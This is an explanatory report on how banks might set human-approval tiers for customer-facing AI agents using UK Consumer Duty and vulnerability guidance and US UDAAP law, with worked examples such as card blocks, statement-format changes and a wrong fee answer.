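# Using Customer Vulnerability and Conduct Rules to Set Approval Tiers for AI Agents in Banks

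## Approval tiers for AI agents and what a money limit leaves out

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in a bank's systems, such as changing a record or sending a payment, rather than only giving information. A bank that lets agents act on customers' accounts has to decide which actions need a person's approval. One way to do this is to sort the actions into approval tiers. All actions in a tier share one rule on whether a person must approve them, who must do so and when. The simplest way to sort actions into tiers is by how much money they move.

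A money limit misses actions that move little or no money but still harm the customer. Two ideas from financial regulation help describe that harm. Conduct rules govern how a firm must treat its customers, rather than its capital or solvency. A characteristic of vulnerability is a circumstance related to a person's health, life events, resilience or capability that makes them more open to harm, such as poor eyesight or a recent bereavement. In the UK, the most important conduct rules for retail customers are the Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) brought into force in July 2023. In the United States, a federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices partly overlaps with the Duty. None of these rules prescribes approval tiers, so a bank that bases tiers on them is drawing its own inferences.

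### What an agent does in a retail bank

An AI agent can act on a customer's behalf, whereas a chatbot that explains an overdraft fee leaves the next step to the customer. For example, if a customer writes that she has moved house, the agent can work out which systems hold her address, change it in each one, check that the changes went through and tell her so, all without following a prewritten sequence of steps.

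Sheldon Mills led a review of AI in retail finance for the FCA, which published his report, the Mills Review, in July 2026. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) gives preparing an application, updating a customer record and starting a payment as examples of what an agent might do. He also remarks that people now apply the word "agentic" to older rules-based workflows with very little autonomy. A bank can tell what such a workflow will do by reading its rules, but a genuine agent decides how to carry out a task and when to ask for help, so the bank has to limit the actions it can take.

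The tiers discussed here are for the bank's own agents. Customers may also use their own agents to deal with a bank, which raises separate problems of identity and consent.

According to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were working with the FCA in December 2025 as they prepared to trial AI agents with retail customers. The plans were fairly modest. Starling's chief information officer described a tool that would set up standing orders and spending trackers when a customer asked for a budget. An executive at Lloyds thought savings might one day move automatically into tax-free accounts, if customers had agreed beforehand.

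By July 2026, more than half of industry respondents to surveys were piloting or deploying agentic AI, according to Mills, though mostly in a narrow scope and under human oversight. That figure counts firms, so a bank with one small pilot counts as much as a bank with twenty live agents. In August, Starling's AI chief argued in TechRadar's *We've removed the biggest barrier to customer AI adoption* (2026) that agentic AI can help customers with their money. PYMNTS's *Starling Founder Launches Agentic AI-Focused Bank Lockwood* (2026) reports that Starling's founder, Anne Boden, is starting a new bank around the technology. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reported that the FCA, in late November, saw firms across financial services moving from experiments to deployment. Customer-facing agents are therefore past the planning stage, but the evidence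 does not show how many actions they now take without anyone's approval.

### Where a person can step in

For any given action a bank has four usual choices:

- The agent acts freely, and the bank keeps a log.
- The agent acts, and staff check a sample of its actions later.
- The agent queues the action, which takes effect after a set delay unless somebody stops it.
- The agent prepares the action and waits until a person approves it.

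The options in this list differ in purpose as well as strictness. Suppose staff check a random 2% of an agent's actions. When the agent makes a mistake, there is a 98% chance that nobody reviews the affected customer's case. If it makes the same mistake 100 times, the chance that at least one appears in the sample is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Sampling is therefore a decent way for the bank to learn that its agent is repeating a mistake, but it does little for the first customers affected.

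A delay protects the customer only if somebody looks at the queue, or if the customer sees a notice and understands it in time. Waiting can also harm the customer. If a thief has the customer's card, a one-hour delay before the agent blocks it gives the thief another hour to make purchases.

Approval in advance gives a person the best chance to stop a mistake, but it takes staff time and slows service. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, said regulators' expectations about keeping a "human in the loop" (a person who takes part in the decision) are unclear for agents, and that such requirements can look fundamentally at odds with the technology. The objection has some merit, because an agent that stops for a signature at every step saves little work. But it applies to blanket approval, and tiers let a bank require approval for some actions and not others.

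The person who approves an agent's action can be a customer as well as a bank employee. In one of Mills's examples, an AI system drafts a report of suspicious activity and an analyst approves the filing. In another, an agent switches a customer's savings between providers and the customer authorises each step. Customers seem to care about being asked. Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 UK adults for the review, and 30% said they would definitely or probably use AI that took actions but asked permission each time, compared with 20% for AI that acted alone on instructions set beforehand. These are stated intentions about products that most respondents had never tried, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

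Mills arranges all this by what is left for the human to do. His spectrum has five roles, which run from least to most autonomy for the AI:

| Human's role | How the work divides | Example from the Mills Review |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | AI summarises product terms |
| Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | AI compares savings products as the user refines the search |
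| Consultant | AI leads and the human gives guidance | AI builds a switching plan and asks for preferences |
| Approver | AI acts and the human signs off key steps | AI prepares a transfer for approval |
| Observer | AI acts within agreed limits and the human monitors | AI executes approved actions and logs them for review |

Mills describes the consultant role slightly inconsistently. In his executive summary, the AI recommends and the human decides. Elsewhere, the AI carries out the task itself and asks for guidance when it needs it. Anyone who uses the spectrum to set approval tiers should decide which version they mean, because in the first the agent does nothing to the customer's account before the human decides.

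The spectrum is also coarse at the end where approval tiers matter most. When an action waits for approval, the human is an approver. The human would be an observer whether the agent acts freely, has its actions sampled later or acts after a delay, although these three arrangements give the customer quite different levels of protection.

### A tier table with only money in it

A bank could match the four choices to four bands of money. The thresholds in this table are invented, but the design is a natural first attempt:

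| Money the action moves | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| None, or less than £100 | Act freely |
| £100 to £999.99 | Act, with a sample for staff to check later |
| £1,000 to £2,499.99 | Act after a 24-hour delay |
| £2,500 or more | Act only after approval |

Because every payment has an amount, a computer can assign its approval tier without any judgement, and an auditor can check the result. A money limit also caps what the customer or the bank can lose through a single mistaken payment that nobody approved. But it needs a running total, or an agent could send £5,000 in 51 payments of less than £100 without anyone approving them. Agents for corporate clients seem to work in a broadly similar way. Credit Strategy's *How UK banks are deploying AI agents to automate money movement*, an undated trade article, describes agents that deal with routine matters quickly and call in a human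 for exceptions.

Now consider three actions by an agent in a retail bank.

Action A moves £5,000 between a customer's own accounts, say from her current account to her savings. According to the table, it needs approval. The money remains hers, and if the agent made a mistake, the bank can usually move the money back the same day, although a large bill due that morning would make the mistake more serious.

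Action B blocks a customer's card just after a £400 benefit payment arrives. The action moves no money, so under the money table the agent may act freely. The £400 is still in the account, but if the card is the customer's only practical way to spend, he can't buy food until somebody lifts the block. The block may be justified, since it saves the £400 if a thief has the card. Justified and mistaken blocks fall in the same row of the table, so no person reviews either.

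Action C switches a customer who needs large print to app-only statements. Again no money moves, so the agent may act freely. The bank can undo the change in seconds once it knows about it, but it may not find out. A customer who cannot read her statements on a phone may miss a new fee or a payment she never made, and so have no reason to complain. Asking for her approval through the app would not help much.

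Changing the thresholds does not fix this. In any table that gets stricter as the sum rises, an action that moves £5,000 faces at least as much control as one that moves nothing. To have a person approve B and C, a bank would have to require approval for every action at £0, including each corrected postcode, and for A and every other payment.

A better money limit would count the money an action affects, whether or not that money moves. Action B would then count as £400 and go into the sampling band, where staff might review it a week after the customer needed the money for food. Action C would still have no sum attached.

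The bank could instead keep a list of action types that always need approval, and include card blocks on it. That would catch B, but it would also delay every block on a stolen card and treat a customer with three other cards the same as a customer with none. To tell those cases apart, the bank needs information about the customer and the timing that the amount doesn't provide.

### What the Mills Review expects

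Mills expects retail finance to settle on a risk-tiered model. Firms would automate more of the work that is routine and easy to reverse, but would need stronger controls where an action is high value or "material to a customer outcome". Either condition is enough. A money table covers only the first, but actions B and C could qualify under the second.

He lets the firm decide where a human should be involved, and lists approval before the action, supervision while a workflow runs, and review by exception as options. He says complex complaints, disputed transactions, and cases of possible fraud or financial loss are more likely to need a person. Most people in a bank would already recognise those as serious. A change of statement format is a harder case for the second test, because only the customer would see it as more than routine administration.

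The review's forecasts and advice are not binding. The FCA's board and executive decide what to do with its recommendations, and by October 2026 the regulator was folding six of them into existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) points out that Mills did not recommend any AI-specific regulation. The FCA also says it plans no extra regulations for AI and would rather give firms flexibility than detailed rules.

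The FCA's recent statements push firms towards limits of some kind. The regulator published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November. According to Albu's summary, firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks follow and which controls those risks require. Responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers even when a third party supplied the system. Six days later, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reported the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

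Each bank still has to decide where to set those limits. The money limit is fairly easy, since a bank can choose a figure and defend it. The bank also has to decide what makes an action material to a customer, and the closest thing to an official answer is in conduct rules that the FCA wrote before banks had AI agents to govern.

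## What the UK Consumer Duty and vulnerability guidance ask a bank to treat as harm

The Consumer Duty starts with Principle 12 of the Handbook, the FCA's rulebook: "A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." Most of the detail is in one chapter, *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty*, which covers products and services, including payment services. A card block or a changed address therefore falls under the Duty whether a clerk or an AI agent does the work.

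The FCA labels each paragraph of the chapter with a letter. R marks a rule, which binds the bank, and G marks guidance, which explains how the FCA reads the rules or gives examples. A bank may comply with a rule in a way the guidance doesn't describe, though it should expect to explain itself. Outside the Handbook, the FCA's much longer *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* gives its view of how firms might comply. Most of the detail useful for setting approval tiers is guidance, and the FCA wrote all of it for firms in general, without mentioning AI agents.

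### Three rules and four outcomes

The FCA limits what "good outcomes" requires of a firm. Under one of the binding paragraphs, Principle 12 requires only that a firm follow three cross-cutting rules. The firm must act in good faith towards retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and enable and support them to pursue their financial objectives.

Good faith means honesty, fair and open dealing, and conduct that fits what customers can reasonably expect. Under the guidance, a firm can fall short by taking advantage of a customer's characteristics of vulnerability in a way likely to cause detriment, or by doing the same activity faster or better when it benefits the firm than when it benefits the customer, without objective justification. Suppose a bank lets its agent block a card in a second but makes the customer wait three days for a person to approve unblocking it. The risk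 of fraud may justify some of that gap, but the bank still needs to have considered it. A table that sets approval tiers by the amount of money moved would not prompt the bank to do so, because neither action moves any money.

Under the rule about financial objectives, a bank that gives no advice can assume that its customers want to use and enjoy the full benefits of the product, unless it knows or could reasonably be expected to know otherwise. For a current account, those benefits surely include paying for food and seeing where the money went. In its guidance on this rule, the FCA also says that customers should have the information and support they need when they need it, and should be able to use, switch or leave a product without unreasonable barriers or delay.

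Below the three rules are four outcomes, each with its own set of rules. In A&O Shearman's *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty*, the law firm summarises them as follows:

- Products and services are fit for purpose and reach the right customers.
- Prices are fair for the benefits the customer gets.
- Communications are clear, fair and timely.
- Customer support is accessible and effective for as long as the customer has the product.

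These outcomes help define the three cross-cutting rules, but the rules require more than the outcomes cover, so a bank can't treat the four outcomes as a complete checklist. An agent that services existing accounts will mostly affect the last two, consumer understanding and consumer support. For example, changing the format of a statement can affect what a customer understands, and blocking her card can affect whether she can get help.

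The Duty's closest equivalent to an approval step is in its rules on customer support. These require appropriate friction in customer journeys, meaning pauses or checks that lower the risk of harm and give people a chance to weigh their options, but forbid unreasonable barriers. An agent that asks a customer to confirm a large transfer to a new payee is probably adding useful friction, while a two-day wait for staff to confirm a corrected postcode looks more like a barrier. The FCA was writing about friction in customers' own decisions, so applying the idea to a bank's internal sign-off is an inference.

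### What counts as harm, and when a bank should foresee it

The FCA does not define "foreseeable harm" in the chapter, as the law firm Browne Jacobson noted in *Consumer duty what are the ramifications of foreseeable harm* before the Duty took effect. A bank has to work out the meaning from the surrounding rules and examples.

The rule does not limit harm to financial harm. The text gives good support for counting lost access and lost time. Under the guidance, firms should make sure customers face no unreasonable barriers to switching or complaining, give them time to find an alternative when a product ends, and avoid unreasonable delay when they use or leave a product. Distress has less support, because the FCA does not name it in its section on the cross-cutting rules. However, the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides complaints that firms and customers cannot settle, can award money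 for distress or inconvenience as well as for financial loss, so a bank that left out distress would be measuring harm more narrowly than the Ombudsman does.

Some evidence suggests that lost access falls unevenly. The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* reports an online survey of 2,000 UK adults that Opinium conducted for the trade body in April 2026. Among adults who met the FCA's definition of vulnerability, 17% left a banking or payment task incomplete, compared with 5% of the rest. The survey does not establish how those unfinished tasks affected people, and an online survey misses the people least able to bank online. Still, an unfinished task is a kind of harm that a bank could not detect from the payment amount.

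The FCA judges whether harm was foreseeable by the standard of a prudent firm that carries on the same activity with the same product and takes proper account of its customers' needs and characteristics. The test is objective, so a bank can't excuse itself by saying that nobody there thought of the problem. Browne Jacobson also quote a limit on the rule, that firms are responsible only for harm that was reasonably foreseeable at the time.

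The harms a bank can foresee change as it learns. Under the guidance, firms should respond to emerging trends that reveal new sources of harm throughout their ongoing relationship with a customer. In February 2026 the FCA restated the rule as identifying and mitigating risks before they materialise, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes new webpage about the Consumer Duty* (2026). Suppose ten customers complain that an agent blocked their only card on the day their benefits arrived. The bank might have argued that it could not have foreseen the first case, but it would struggle to argue this about an eleventh.

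An agent may also widen what a bank could reasonably be expected to know. A busy clerk might miss a note from 2022 that a customer needs large print, but an agent with access to the record can read every note before it changes anything. This conclusion isn't in any rule, but a bank has a weak excuse if its agent has access to the note and overlooks it. Even without a note, the bank can foresee that a switch to app-only statements will hurt some customers, though it can't tell which ones.

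The Duty's cross-cutting rules apply to a firm's interactions with individual customers and, when it designs a product or sets a price, to the target market, the customers for whom it intends the product. A bank that writes an approval rule for all statement changes is making a design decision. When its agent changes one customer's statements, the bank must also consider that customer.

Under one binding paragraph, a firm can cause foreseeable harm by failing to act as well as by acting. For example, a stolen card could stay live while an agent waits for approval to block it. The bank therefore can't assume that a stricter tier is always safer.

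The FCA says the rule does not make firms responsible for preventing all harm. It gives the example of risks that come with a product, such as repossession with a mortgage or a fall in value with most investments. If a customer asks an agent to put £3,000 into a one-year fixed account, she loses access to the money for a year, but the bank does not breach the rule if it reasonably believes she understood and accepted this. The same reasoning does not cover an agent's mistakes, because customers who open a current account do not accept the risk that the bank's software might misread a request.

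When a firm finds that its acts or omissions have caused foreseeable harm, it must act in good faith to put things right, with redress where appropriate. This requirement applies whether the firm learns of the harm from complaints, its own monitoring or another source. It does not help a customer whose problem the firm has not noticed, such as one who cannot read her app-only statements.

### Vulnerability as a matter of degree

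The FCA's main text on vulnerable customers is older than the Duty. It published FG21/1, its guidance on treating vulnerable customers fairly, in February 2021. There it describes a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. It groups those circumstances under four drivers. The examples here apply them to an agent in a bank:

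- Health: a customer with poor eyesight cannot read the small print on a phone after an agent turns off her paper statements.
- Life events: a man whose wife died last week gets a cheerful message, addressed to her, about her new savings rate.
- Resilience, meaning the ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks: a customer with £12 left until payday waits two more days for a £50 refund.
- Capability, which includes financial and digital skills: a customer who has never used the app has to approve a change through it.

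These examples involve little or no money. The harm depends on both the action and the customer, so a bank could not identify it from a list of actions alone or a list of vulnerable customers alone.

The FCA says anyone can become vulnerable, in a passage quoted in Insurance Age's *FCA finds ineffective monitoring of outcomes for vulnerable customers*. *FCA publishes findings on firms treatment of consumers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025), by the law firm Covington, describes vulnerability as a spectrum and says that firms need to fit their definition to their target market. A customer's position on the spectrum also changes. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA review* reports that the FCA accepted at a March 2025 webinar that firms find this difficult to get right because vulnerability can be dynamic. The widower is probably more open to harm this month than he will be in two years. A bank that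 records vulnerability only as yes or no loses the degree and the date, and may also lose the reason. Banks' markers are also inaccurate in other ways, in large part because many customers never tell their bank anything.

FG21/1 asks firms to understand the needs of their vulnerable customers, give staff the skills to respond, reflect those needs in products, service and communications, and check whether these steps are working. The broad aim is that vulnerable customers should do as well as other customers. The debt charity Money Advice Trust also treats this comparison as vital. The FCA does not ask firms to give every vulnerable customer a different service, nor does it require a person to handle their transactions.

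The FCA wants firms to act on what they learn about vulnerable customers. In July 2026 a review under the Duty found that firms still had to improve their treatment of these customers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA spotlights vulnerability in latest Consumer Duty review* (2026). When the FCA asked how firms had adapted their products and services for vulnerable consumers, many described how they identify such people, reports Tuahene (2026) in *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers*. The regulator called these steps encouraging but said firms should also consider how to meet the needs they find. A bank could easily repeat the error with its approval tiers. If a flag sends an action to a reviewer who sees the word "vulnerable" but not "needs large print", the bank has identified the customer as vulnerable without helping her.

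The FCA wrote FG21/1 under older principles about treating customers fairly and communicating clearly, which the Duty replaces wherever it applies. Under the Handbook's guidance, behaviour that departs from such older guidance and would have breached the old principles is likely to breach Principle 12 too, but a firm should not rely on the older guidance alone to show that it complies.

Addleshaw Goddard's *Delivering good outcomes for vulnerable customers* describes an FCA review, finished in March 2025, that asked, among other things, whether the vulnerability guidance, FG21/1, still suited the Duty. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* draws on a survey of 725 firms and a close look at how seven retail banks and building societies handled bereavement and powers of attorney. FG21/1 was still in use in September 2026, when TetraLogical's accessibility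 specialists recommended it to organisations outside finance as well in *Financial Conduct Authority guidance on supporting vulnerable people* (2026).

### How the FCA applies this to AI

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), firms had welcomed the FCA's promise not to write special rules for AI but found it hard to tell how existing rules applied in new and untested situations. At the start of 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise financial policy, recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive and practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how existing rules apply to AI.

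The FCA then asked the industry what good practice looked like. In May it reopened its AI Input Zone, an online consultation, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The trade publication FOW (2026) reported that by June the FCA was discussing how firms oversee AI systems, explain AI-driven decisions and treat customers fairly, particularly those with characteristics of vulnerability.

The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a web page of good practice and areas for improvement, on 19 October and updated it on 1 December. The examples come from the FCA's supervisory work, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms test systems with the regulator's support. The most relevant of the page's three parts covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers. The other two cover governance and operational resilience.

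The examples on customer outcomes cover testing results across different groups of customers, EconoTimes reports. An overall average can hide poor results for one group. In an invented case, an agent makes 95,000 account changes for most customers with an error rate of 0.5%, and 5,000 for customers who use screen readers with an error rate of 5%. That makes 475 plus 250 errors in 100,000 changes, or about 0.7% overall, which looks fine on the bank's dashboard even though the error rate for customers who use screen readers is ten times that for the others.

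The October examples introduce no new requirements. The FCA said the same of an earlier set, on consumer understanding, but added that firms should use those examples to assess their own approach (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA publishes good practice and areas for improvement*, 2026). Its March 2026 guidance on redress went further, saying that examples of good practice show conduct likely to be consistent with a rule and examples of poor practice show conduct unlikely to be. If the FCA reads its AI examples the same way, a bank whose agents act like an example of poor practice should expect difficult questions from the regulator. Latham & Watkins expects more scrutiny of firms' AI and advises firms to compare each use with the examples.

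On the law firm WilmerHale's reading in *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), firms should test AI outputs for fairness, suitability and foreseeable harm where AI influences customer servicing or communications. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone said in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass* that AI governance would have to distinguish between uses and apply suitable controls to each. That is close to an argument for tiers, but he put the most weight on decisions with significant financial consequences for customers, which would lead a bank back to setting tiers mostly by the amount of money involved.

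The FCA's page on agentic AI of 24 November has a similar emphasis. According to Albu, the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that initiate transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Card blocks and statement formats are not on that list. But the same page also refers firms to the Consumer Duty and its rule on foreseeable harm, which is much wider. A bank that designed its controls only around that list would leave out much of what the Duty covers.

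According to the page, firms should also understand the controls they need to manage risks in real time and in stress situations. Checking 2% of last week's actions is hardly a real-time control, so a bank that relies on sampling to catch harmful actions may need another control. Either an automatic block or a person could count as a real-time control, and nothing in Albu's account suggests that the FCA prefers one to the other.

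The FCA has come closest to naming an approval step in a text about cyber security. In September 2026 it published observations from firms about the most advanced AI models. The guardrails it lists include human approval for higher-risk actions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi firm frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). The text deals with risks to systems and introduces no new rules, guidance or expectations. A bank can apply the idea to customer risks but can't cite the text as a conduct requirement.

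### Why the Duty gets harder to evidence

Mills found the overall regulatory framework sound, including the Duty. Firms and other respondents to his review asked for clarity about how to govern AI within the present framework rather than for a different one. He worries that accountability becomes harder to trace as people move from doing the work to approving or observing it, especially where models change over time and firms depend on outside suppliers. He also lists outcome testing among the things that AI makes riskier for a firm.

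The same shift makes it harder for a bank to show that it met the Duty. When a clerk changes a customer's statements, the bank can ask her what she knew and why she went ahead. If an agent prepares the change and she only approves it, she may have seen just a one-line summary. She can explain why she approved that summary but may not know about the large-print note the agent failed to mention. An observer watching a dashboard of 10,000 actions may never have seen this one. To show that it took proper care, the bank would need a record of what the agent had read, what it told the approver and which version of the model was running that day. Mills himself calls for a clearer account of what human oversight involves, which a log of approvals does not provide.

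Automation can also remove the chance for staff to notice a problem, such as a caller who sounds confused or frightened. The law firm Linklaters warns about the loss of this kind of contact in *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*. In The Payments Association's survey, the most requested improvement was easier access to a human, at 39%. A reviewer who approves actions in a back office would not meet that request, because the customer cannot talk to them.

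### Whether the rules are too vague to set tiers

None of this gives a bank a threshold for sorting actions into tiers, because the rules rely on words such as "good", "reasonable" and "appropriate". Two careful banks could put the same card block in opposite tiers, and a bank would learn that it had chosen wrongly only when the FCA or the ombudsman disagreed. One sign of this uncertainty is that in May 2026, almost three years after the Duty took effect, the consumer group Fairer Finance (2026) ran a webinar for professionals on what constitutes harm and when it becomes foreseeable.

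TheCityUK represents financial and professional services. Its *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that members wanted targeted clarity on how frameworks such as the Duty apply to particular uses of AI, but disagreed on how to provide it. Some would welcome non-binding, scenario-based examples. Others wanted any clarification to rest on clearly defined and evidenced problems, because they feared that examples would become prescriptive rules in practice.

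The FCA replies that its rules are meant to be flexible. In its evidence to the Treasury Committee, it defended a principles-based approach focused on outcomes, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. In FG22/5, it says that the Duty can apply flexibly and dynamically to new products and business models. Its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said in October 2026 that the FCA would not advocate legislative change on AI despite the risks, as reported in Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

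This answers one half of the objection well. If the FCA had listed risky agent actions in 2023, the list would now be badly out of date. It is a weaker answer to the other half, because the FCA also says in FG22/5 that the Duty gives firms more certainty, which is hard to reconcile with three years of firms asking what it means.

Even without a threshold, the rules are useful because they identify the facts that matter, and those facts are often enough to settle the clear cases. A bank can tell without a precise definition of harm that blocking a man's only card on the day his benefits arrive is worse than correcting his postcode. For the harder cases in between, it will have to draw its own lines and give its reasons. It does not have to use tiers to do this. It could keep its money table and protect customers in other ways, such as never letting the agent change a statement format.

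### What to ask about a single action

This table lists six questions about any action an agent is about to take. They are inferred from the rules and guidance, since the FCA has published no such list. The last column gives the status of the text behind each question.

| Question about the action | Basis in the Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Would a prudent bank expect the action, or a delay to it, to hurt this customer? | Avoid causing foreseeable harm, by act or omission | Rule, with the "prudent firm" test in guidance |
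| Will the customer lose the use of money, an account or a way to reach the bank? | No unreasonable barriers or delay | Guidance on the cross-cutting rules |
| Does the bank know, or should it know, something about the customer that makes harm more likely or worse? | Take account of characteristics of vulnerability | Guidance on the cross-cutting rules |
| Will the customer find out about the action in time, and in a form she can use? | Information and support when customers need it | Guidance on the cross-cutting rules |
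| Would the bank act as quickly and carefully if the benefit went to the customer? | Act in good faith | Rule, with this example in guidance |
| If the action is wrong, how will the bank discover it and put it right? | Rectify foreseeable harm once identified | Rule about putting it right; the need to plan for discovery is inferred |

The £5,000 transfer between a customer's own accounts raises little concern under any of the six questions, unless a large bill is due that day. The switch to app-only statements raises serious concern under the third, fourth and sixth if the customer needs large print, but none if she reads everything on her phone and asked for the change.

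The card block is harder to judge. If the card is the customer's only means of spending and £400 in benefits has just arrived, the answer to the first two questions is plainly yes. But if a thief has the card, a prudent bank would expect a delay in blocking it to harm the customer too, perhaps by the whole £400. The bank has to compare the two harms within seconds, and the Duty requires it to take both seriously but provides no method for weighing one against the other.

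## What US law on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices asks a bank to treat as harm

US federal law comes closer than the Consumer Duty to providing a method for weighing one harm against another, but only in one of its three tests. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices (UDAAP) in consumer finance and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the ban.

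Section 5536 of title 12 of the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code, 2024 Edition* (2024) bans unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and section 5531 sets out when the CFPB may call a practice unfair or abusive. The ban covers banks and their service providers, so a company that supplies a bank's AI agent may be liable as well as the bank. Neither section mentions AI or approval steps.

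### The three tests

The statute does not define "deceptive", so the table uses the test from the CFPB's *Consumer Laws and Regulations*, the UDAAP chapter of its manual for examiners. The chapter follows the approach of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the general consumer protection agency.

| Term | When an act or practice meets the test | Where the test comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it | Statute |
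| Deceptive | It misleads or is likely to mislead a consumer whose interpretation is reasonable, on a point that is material | CFPB manual |
| Abusive | It materially interferes with a consumer's understanding of a term or condition, or it takes unreasonable advantage of her lack of understanding, her inability to protect her interests, or her reasonable reliance on the firm to act in her interests | Statute |

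An act needs to meet only one of the tests to be unlawful.

The CFPB's index to its examination manual, *Supervision Exam Manual*, listed the October 2012 version of the UDAAP chapter as current in July 2026. The CFPB had revised the chapter in 2022 so that examiners could treat discrimination as an unfair practice. A federal judge in Texas threw out the revision in September 2023, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The manual is guidance for examiners and does not bind the CFPB, but it is the agency's fullest general explanation of the tests.

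### A wrong answer about a fee

Suppose a customer asks an agent to wire $80 to her son and asks whether there is a fee. The agent says there is none and sends the wire, and the bank charges her $25. If tiers were based only on the amount of money, the agent could probably do all of this without approval, because $80 is a small payment.

Deception is the easiest of the three to show. The agent told her something false, she had good reason to believe it, and examiners presume that information about costs is material. It doesn't matter whether the bank meant to mislead her. Having the correct fee in the terms and conditions may not protect the bank either, because the CFPB warns in the manual that fine print may not cure a misleading statement.

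When a firm aims a message at a group, such as older people or people in financial distress, examiners judge it from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. The message can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of the group. A bank that promotes its agent to pensioners should therefore test the agent's answers on pensioners.

Unfairness is harder to show. The $25 fee is a real injury, and she could not reasonably have avoided it, since she asked about it and got the wrong answer. But the injury must also be weighed against the benefits of the practice, and the result depends on how the practice is defined. If the practice is "using an agent to send wires", customers get a faster service, which might outweigh some wrong fees, but if it is "charging a fee after telling customers there is none", the benefits are close to zero.

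The examples in the manual support the narrower description. In one, the FTC took action against a mortgage company that allegedly failed to release its claims on customers' homes after they had repaid their loans. The analysis considers only the benefits of that failure, of which there were none, and not those of mortgage servicing in general.

An abusiveness claim could rest on either of two grounds. The first is that the wrong answer interfered with the customer's understanding of a term. The statute doesn't require injury to the customer or gain to the bank on this ground, though it is less clear that an honest mistake would be enough. The second is that the bank took unreasonable advantage of her reliance on it to act in her interests. A bank invites that reliance when it advertises its agent as a personal assistant working for the customer. It has hardly taken unreasonable advantage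 of her if it refunds the $25 when she complains, but the claim is much stronger if staff discover the mistake and the bank keeps everyone's fees.

### Small injuries to many people

Under the manual, a practice that does a small amount of harm to a large number of people may count as substantial injury, so even a $25 fee could qualify if enough customers are charged it. The CFPB does not say how many people or how many dollars it takes. A significant risk of concrete harm can also be enough, even if no one has lost money yet, but trivial or speculative harm usually isn't.

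This matters more for an agent than for a clerk because an agent can give the same wrong answer about a fee to everyone who asks, while a clerk misleads only the customers she serves. If 5,000 customers ask each week, the wrong fees come to $125,000. Under a money table, these count as 5,000 separate small wires, and a running total for each customer would not show the pattern.

Random checks on 2% of the wires would include about 100 of the affected ones, but the checkers would need to see what the agent had told the customer. If they read the sample only on Fridays, customers may already have paid the full $125,000.

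A bank can infer that it should control an action more tightly when one error could reach many customers before anybody notices, even if each customer loses little. Someone who approves wires one at a time could easily miss such an error, because each wire looks fine on its own. Software that compares the agent's answer with the fee schedule before the wire goes out would probably work better. Human approval may be more useful earlier, when somebody changes the instructions that the agent follows for every customer.

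Complaints can also reveal a repeated error. In its manual, the CFPB tells examiners that a single substantive complaint may justify further review, and that an absence of complaints does not prove that nothing is wrong. It adds that a high volume of refunds can be a warning sign, and that refunds may not appear in a firm's complaint records. A helpful service team that refunds $25 to everyone who objects could therefore hide the error from the people responsible for the agent.

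### Card blocks and statement formats

Whether a practice is unfair depends on its net effect. Suppose an agent blocks 1,000 cards in a month. In 100 cases it stops a thief, saving an average of $400, or $40,000 in total. The other 900 blocks are mistakes, and each costs the customer an average of $20 in late fees and failed payments, or $18,000 in total. The benefits are more than twice the injury, so the practice as a whole is probably not unfair, even though it left nine out of ten affected customers worse off.

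The figures also leave out some kinds of harm. In the manual, the CFPB says that substantial injury usually involves money and that emotional impact will not ordinarily count, except in cases such as harassment by debt collectors. A man who cannot buy food for a day because the agent blocked his only card may not be charged any late fee. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, by contrast, can award money for distress.

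The cost of preventing the injury matters too. Suppose the bank could avoid most of the $18,000 by spending $2,000 a month to text each customer a way to lift a mistaken block within minutes. That blocking saves money overall would then be a poor defence for not sending the texts. The manual has a similar example of a bank that processed unauthorised cheques for telemarketers, when basic checks would have cost it far less than its customers lost. Human review is likewise easier to justify under this test when it costs little compared with the injury it prevents.

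Switching a customer who needs large print to app-only statements may cause no substantial injury if she misses nothing important, but it could still be abusive, depending on why it happened. If the bank told its agent to move as many customers as possible off paper to save postage, and the agent switched her despite a note about large print, the bank gained from her inability to protect her interests. If the agent misread a request, the bank gained almost nothing. The change to her account is the same in both cases, so the bank needs a record of the agent's instructions as well as its actions to tell them apart. The Americans with Disabilities Act may protect her more directly.

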